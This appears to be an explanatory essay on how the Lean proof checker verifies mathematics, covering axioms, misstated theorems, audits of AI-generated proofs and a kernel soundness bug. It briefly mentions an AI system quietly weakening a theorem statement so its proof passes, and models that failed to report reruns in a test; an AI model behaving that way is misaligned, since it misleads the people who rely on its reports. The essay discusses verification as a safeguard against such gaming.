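A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician can accept the result after reading almost none of the argument. A debate judge, by contrast, checks one disputed step and relies on an opponent to have found the right one. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models in October 2026, and that the models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. People could not have read all the papers in the weeks that followed, but 290 of the theorems came with code for the proof checker Lean.

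### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are both code. A person or an AI system writes the proof using shortcuts and automated search. Lean expands the proof into a proof term, an expression that spells out every inference, and a program called the kernel checks the term against the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic.

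*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms. The result doesn't depend on the author's honesty, skill or prose style. Suppose step 700,000 of a proof applies a rule that holds only for non-zero numbers. A human reader might not notice if the proof never shows that the number isn't zero. The kernel accepts the step only if the term also contains a proof of that, and it rejects the whole proof if even one step is bad.

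The reader gets only a yes or a no, which is at most one bit of information. That is enough to establish whether the file proves the statement, because the question has only two possible answers, the rules of logic define exactly what counts as a correct step, and the kernel checks the full proof.

### What a person still has to read

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. A reader therefore has to check the formal statement, the definitions it depends on, and the axioms, which are claims the proof uses without proving.

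Axioms are the easiest part to check. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) formally states a famous theorem about symmetry and, to leave out proofs, openly adds an axiom that makes every proposition true. With that axiom, Lean would also accept that 1 = 2. A one-line command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three are standard: that equivalent statements are equal, that one may choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that things declared equivalent count as equal in a new structure built from them. An unfinished proof appears in the list as another axiom, "sorryAx".

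A reader also has to trust Lean's logic as a whole. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory can when it also assumes that infinitely many "inaccessible" infinities exist. Most mathematics needs somewhat weaker assumptions.

### A true theorem with the wrong title

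Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a misleading version of it on purpose. In simplified form, it runs:

For every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic this is Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards, because a difference of zero means that p + q equals n. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. If p and q are both 3, their sum is 6, and 6 − n is 0 for every even n from 6 upwards. The same pair therefore always works, and the proof is trivial.

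Six kernel checks correctly accepted Karazoupis's version, because the formal statement is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 gave the correct sum only for 6. A reader could find the fault by trying n = 20, or avoid it by writing p + q = n. Checking the proof line by line would not reveal it, because every line is valid.

Proof checking catches some misstated theorems. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false and no proof of it will compile. Lean's kernel therefore protects readers against statements that are accidentally false, but not against ones that are accidentally too weak. It accepts proofs of both the weak statement and the intended one, so its verdict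 can't distinguish a theorem that matches its title from one that is too weak (d′ = 0).

### Auditing the statements

The Xena Project reports that for around 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result in these cases, and the papers may well be right. But someone who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would be wrong for about 13% of these theorems.

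The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* audited its 26 Lean files using four questions from the Xena Project post: does the code state what the page claims, does it compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel accept it? Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

Lean Language Reference sets out a series of increasingly strict checks:

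| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this statement |
| List of axioms | No gaps or home-made axioms in anything the proof relies on |
| lean4checker | Stored proofs go through the kernel again, which exposes some theorems that bypassed it |
| comparator | The proved statement matches one that the reader wrote in a separate, trusted file |

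The guide recommends the last check for any proof that might be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Comparator prevents an AI system from making its job easier by quietly weakening the statement. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems also has each new problem statement reviewed and the solutions checked automatically.

None of this helps if the trusted file is wrong, and some statements are very long. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library lacks. One way to test definitions is to prove known facts about them. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs many of these algebraic objects and proves their sizes and other properties. The group M₁₁, for example, has 7,920 elements, and a proof of this would probably fail if someone had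 mistyped the group's definition.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem places each of them in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. For years, the short version was a 350-page overview. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the theorem's history to examine the role of trust and consensus in mathematics.

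Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. They produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published articles, such as misprints and missing conditions, and 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a component of the proof. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49), and Axiom repaired the argument with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

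Mathematicians had relied on that proof for 40 years. They were right about the theorem but had missed a flaw in the proof, so their correct verdict was weak evidence that anyone had checked every step. The share of problems that human readers catch can't be calculated from this case, because the 34 problems don't include those that readers had already found and fixed.

A reader can learn what Axiom proved while skipping nearly all of the code. Xena Project estimates that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At ten seconds a line, reading those would take two working days, while reading all 43.1 million lines of the project would take about 60 working years. Yet the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

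The post argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof passed the check. If the definition of the Monster, the largest exception, had mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel would have accepted no proof of it. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list fit every group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

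### A certificate and four human readers

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. In the polynomial

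0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, and no other bit has more than 0.02. The conjecture says that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the next, and soon predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs.

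Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, did not yet understand the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. A 2019 attempt at a proof had turned out to be wrong.

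Four of those experts published an explanation within days. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), divides the argument into four main steps, connects each step to earlier research, and compares one of them with a conjecture by other mathematicians. It also simplifies the presentation, but this gives a weaker numerical bound. Readers can learn from the paper why the theorem is true and which ideas might work on other problems, neither of which they could learn from the certificate. The evidence for the stronger bound is still the original proof and its certificate.

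Expert readers can also explain what a theorem means. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which the conjecture's authors had never expected to exist, and does not affect the famous algorithm for factoring large numbers. The formal statement was correct but did not prevent this misreading.

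Mathematicians can also verify a proof they don't fully understand. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it in Lean without fully understanding it.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the fault.

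In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, because he knows of no case in which one has caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. The Collatz case supports this doubt less than it seems to, because the copy of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old. Its developers had since fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof that Lean accepted.

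Lean now comes with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them under close supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so relying on the proof still requires some trust in older software. Rechecking proofs with outside kernels also doesn't yet scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

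Most readers never run any of these programs. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem an OpenAI proof improved on, recounts in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the new proof correct before reading it, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". In the Proofs and Prompts essay, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls such belief "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair, but anyone with a large enough computer can run the check themselves. The Xena Project post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its author ran out of memory and vouched for nothing until the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

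### Papers, problems and programs

A certificate covers the formal proof, but the written paper may contain a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument. An AI system that translates a faulty argument into Lean can repair or replace it along the way, so the written argument may be wrong even when Lean's kernel accepts the formal proof.

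A proof with a certificate can also be too badly written for experts to use. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, has a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards such a proof, called the paper "so horribly written" that people could not read it without AI help, and complained of irrelevant citations. A proof checker's kernel cannot test whether a paper is clear, because nobody has defined clarity exactly.

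Lean also cannot check research judgment, such as whether a problem was worth solving or whether an AI system's experiment made a fair comparison. A proof checker could not have caught the models that failed to mention their reruns in Epoch AI's test.

People can define some, but not all, of what a program should do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, which describe the required properties and how the processor behaves. The proofs rule out every attack that would violate those properties, but they don't protect against someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

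A specification can also be correct but incomplete. In a presentation, de Moura describes how an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression program, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for data under a gigabyte. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Likewise, if the specification for the gym's billing program had omitted refunds, the faulty version that programmers approved could have come with a valid proof.
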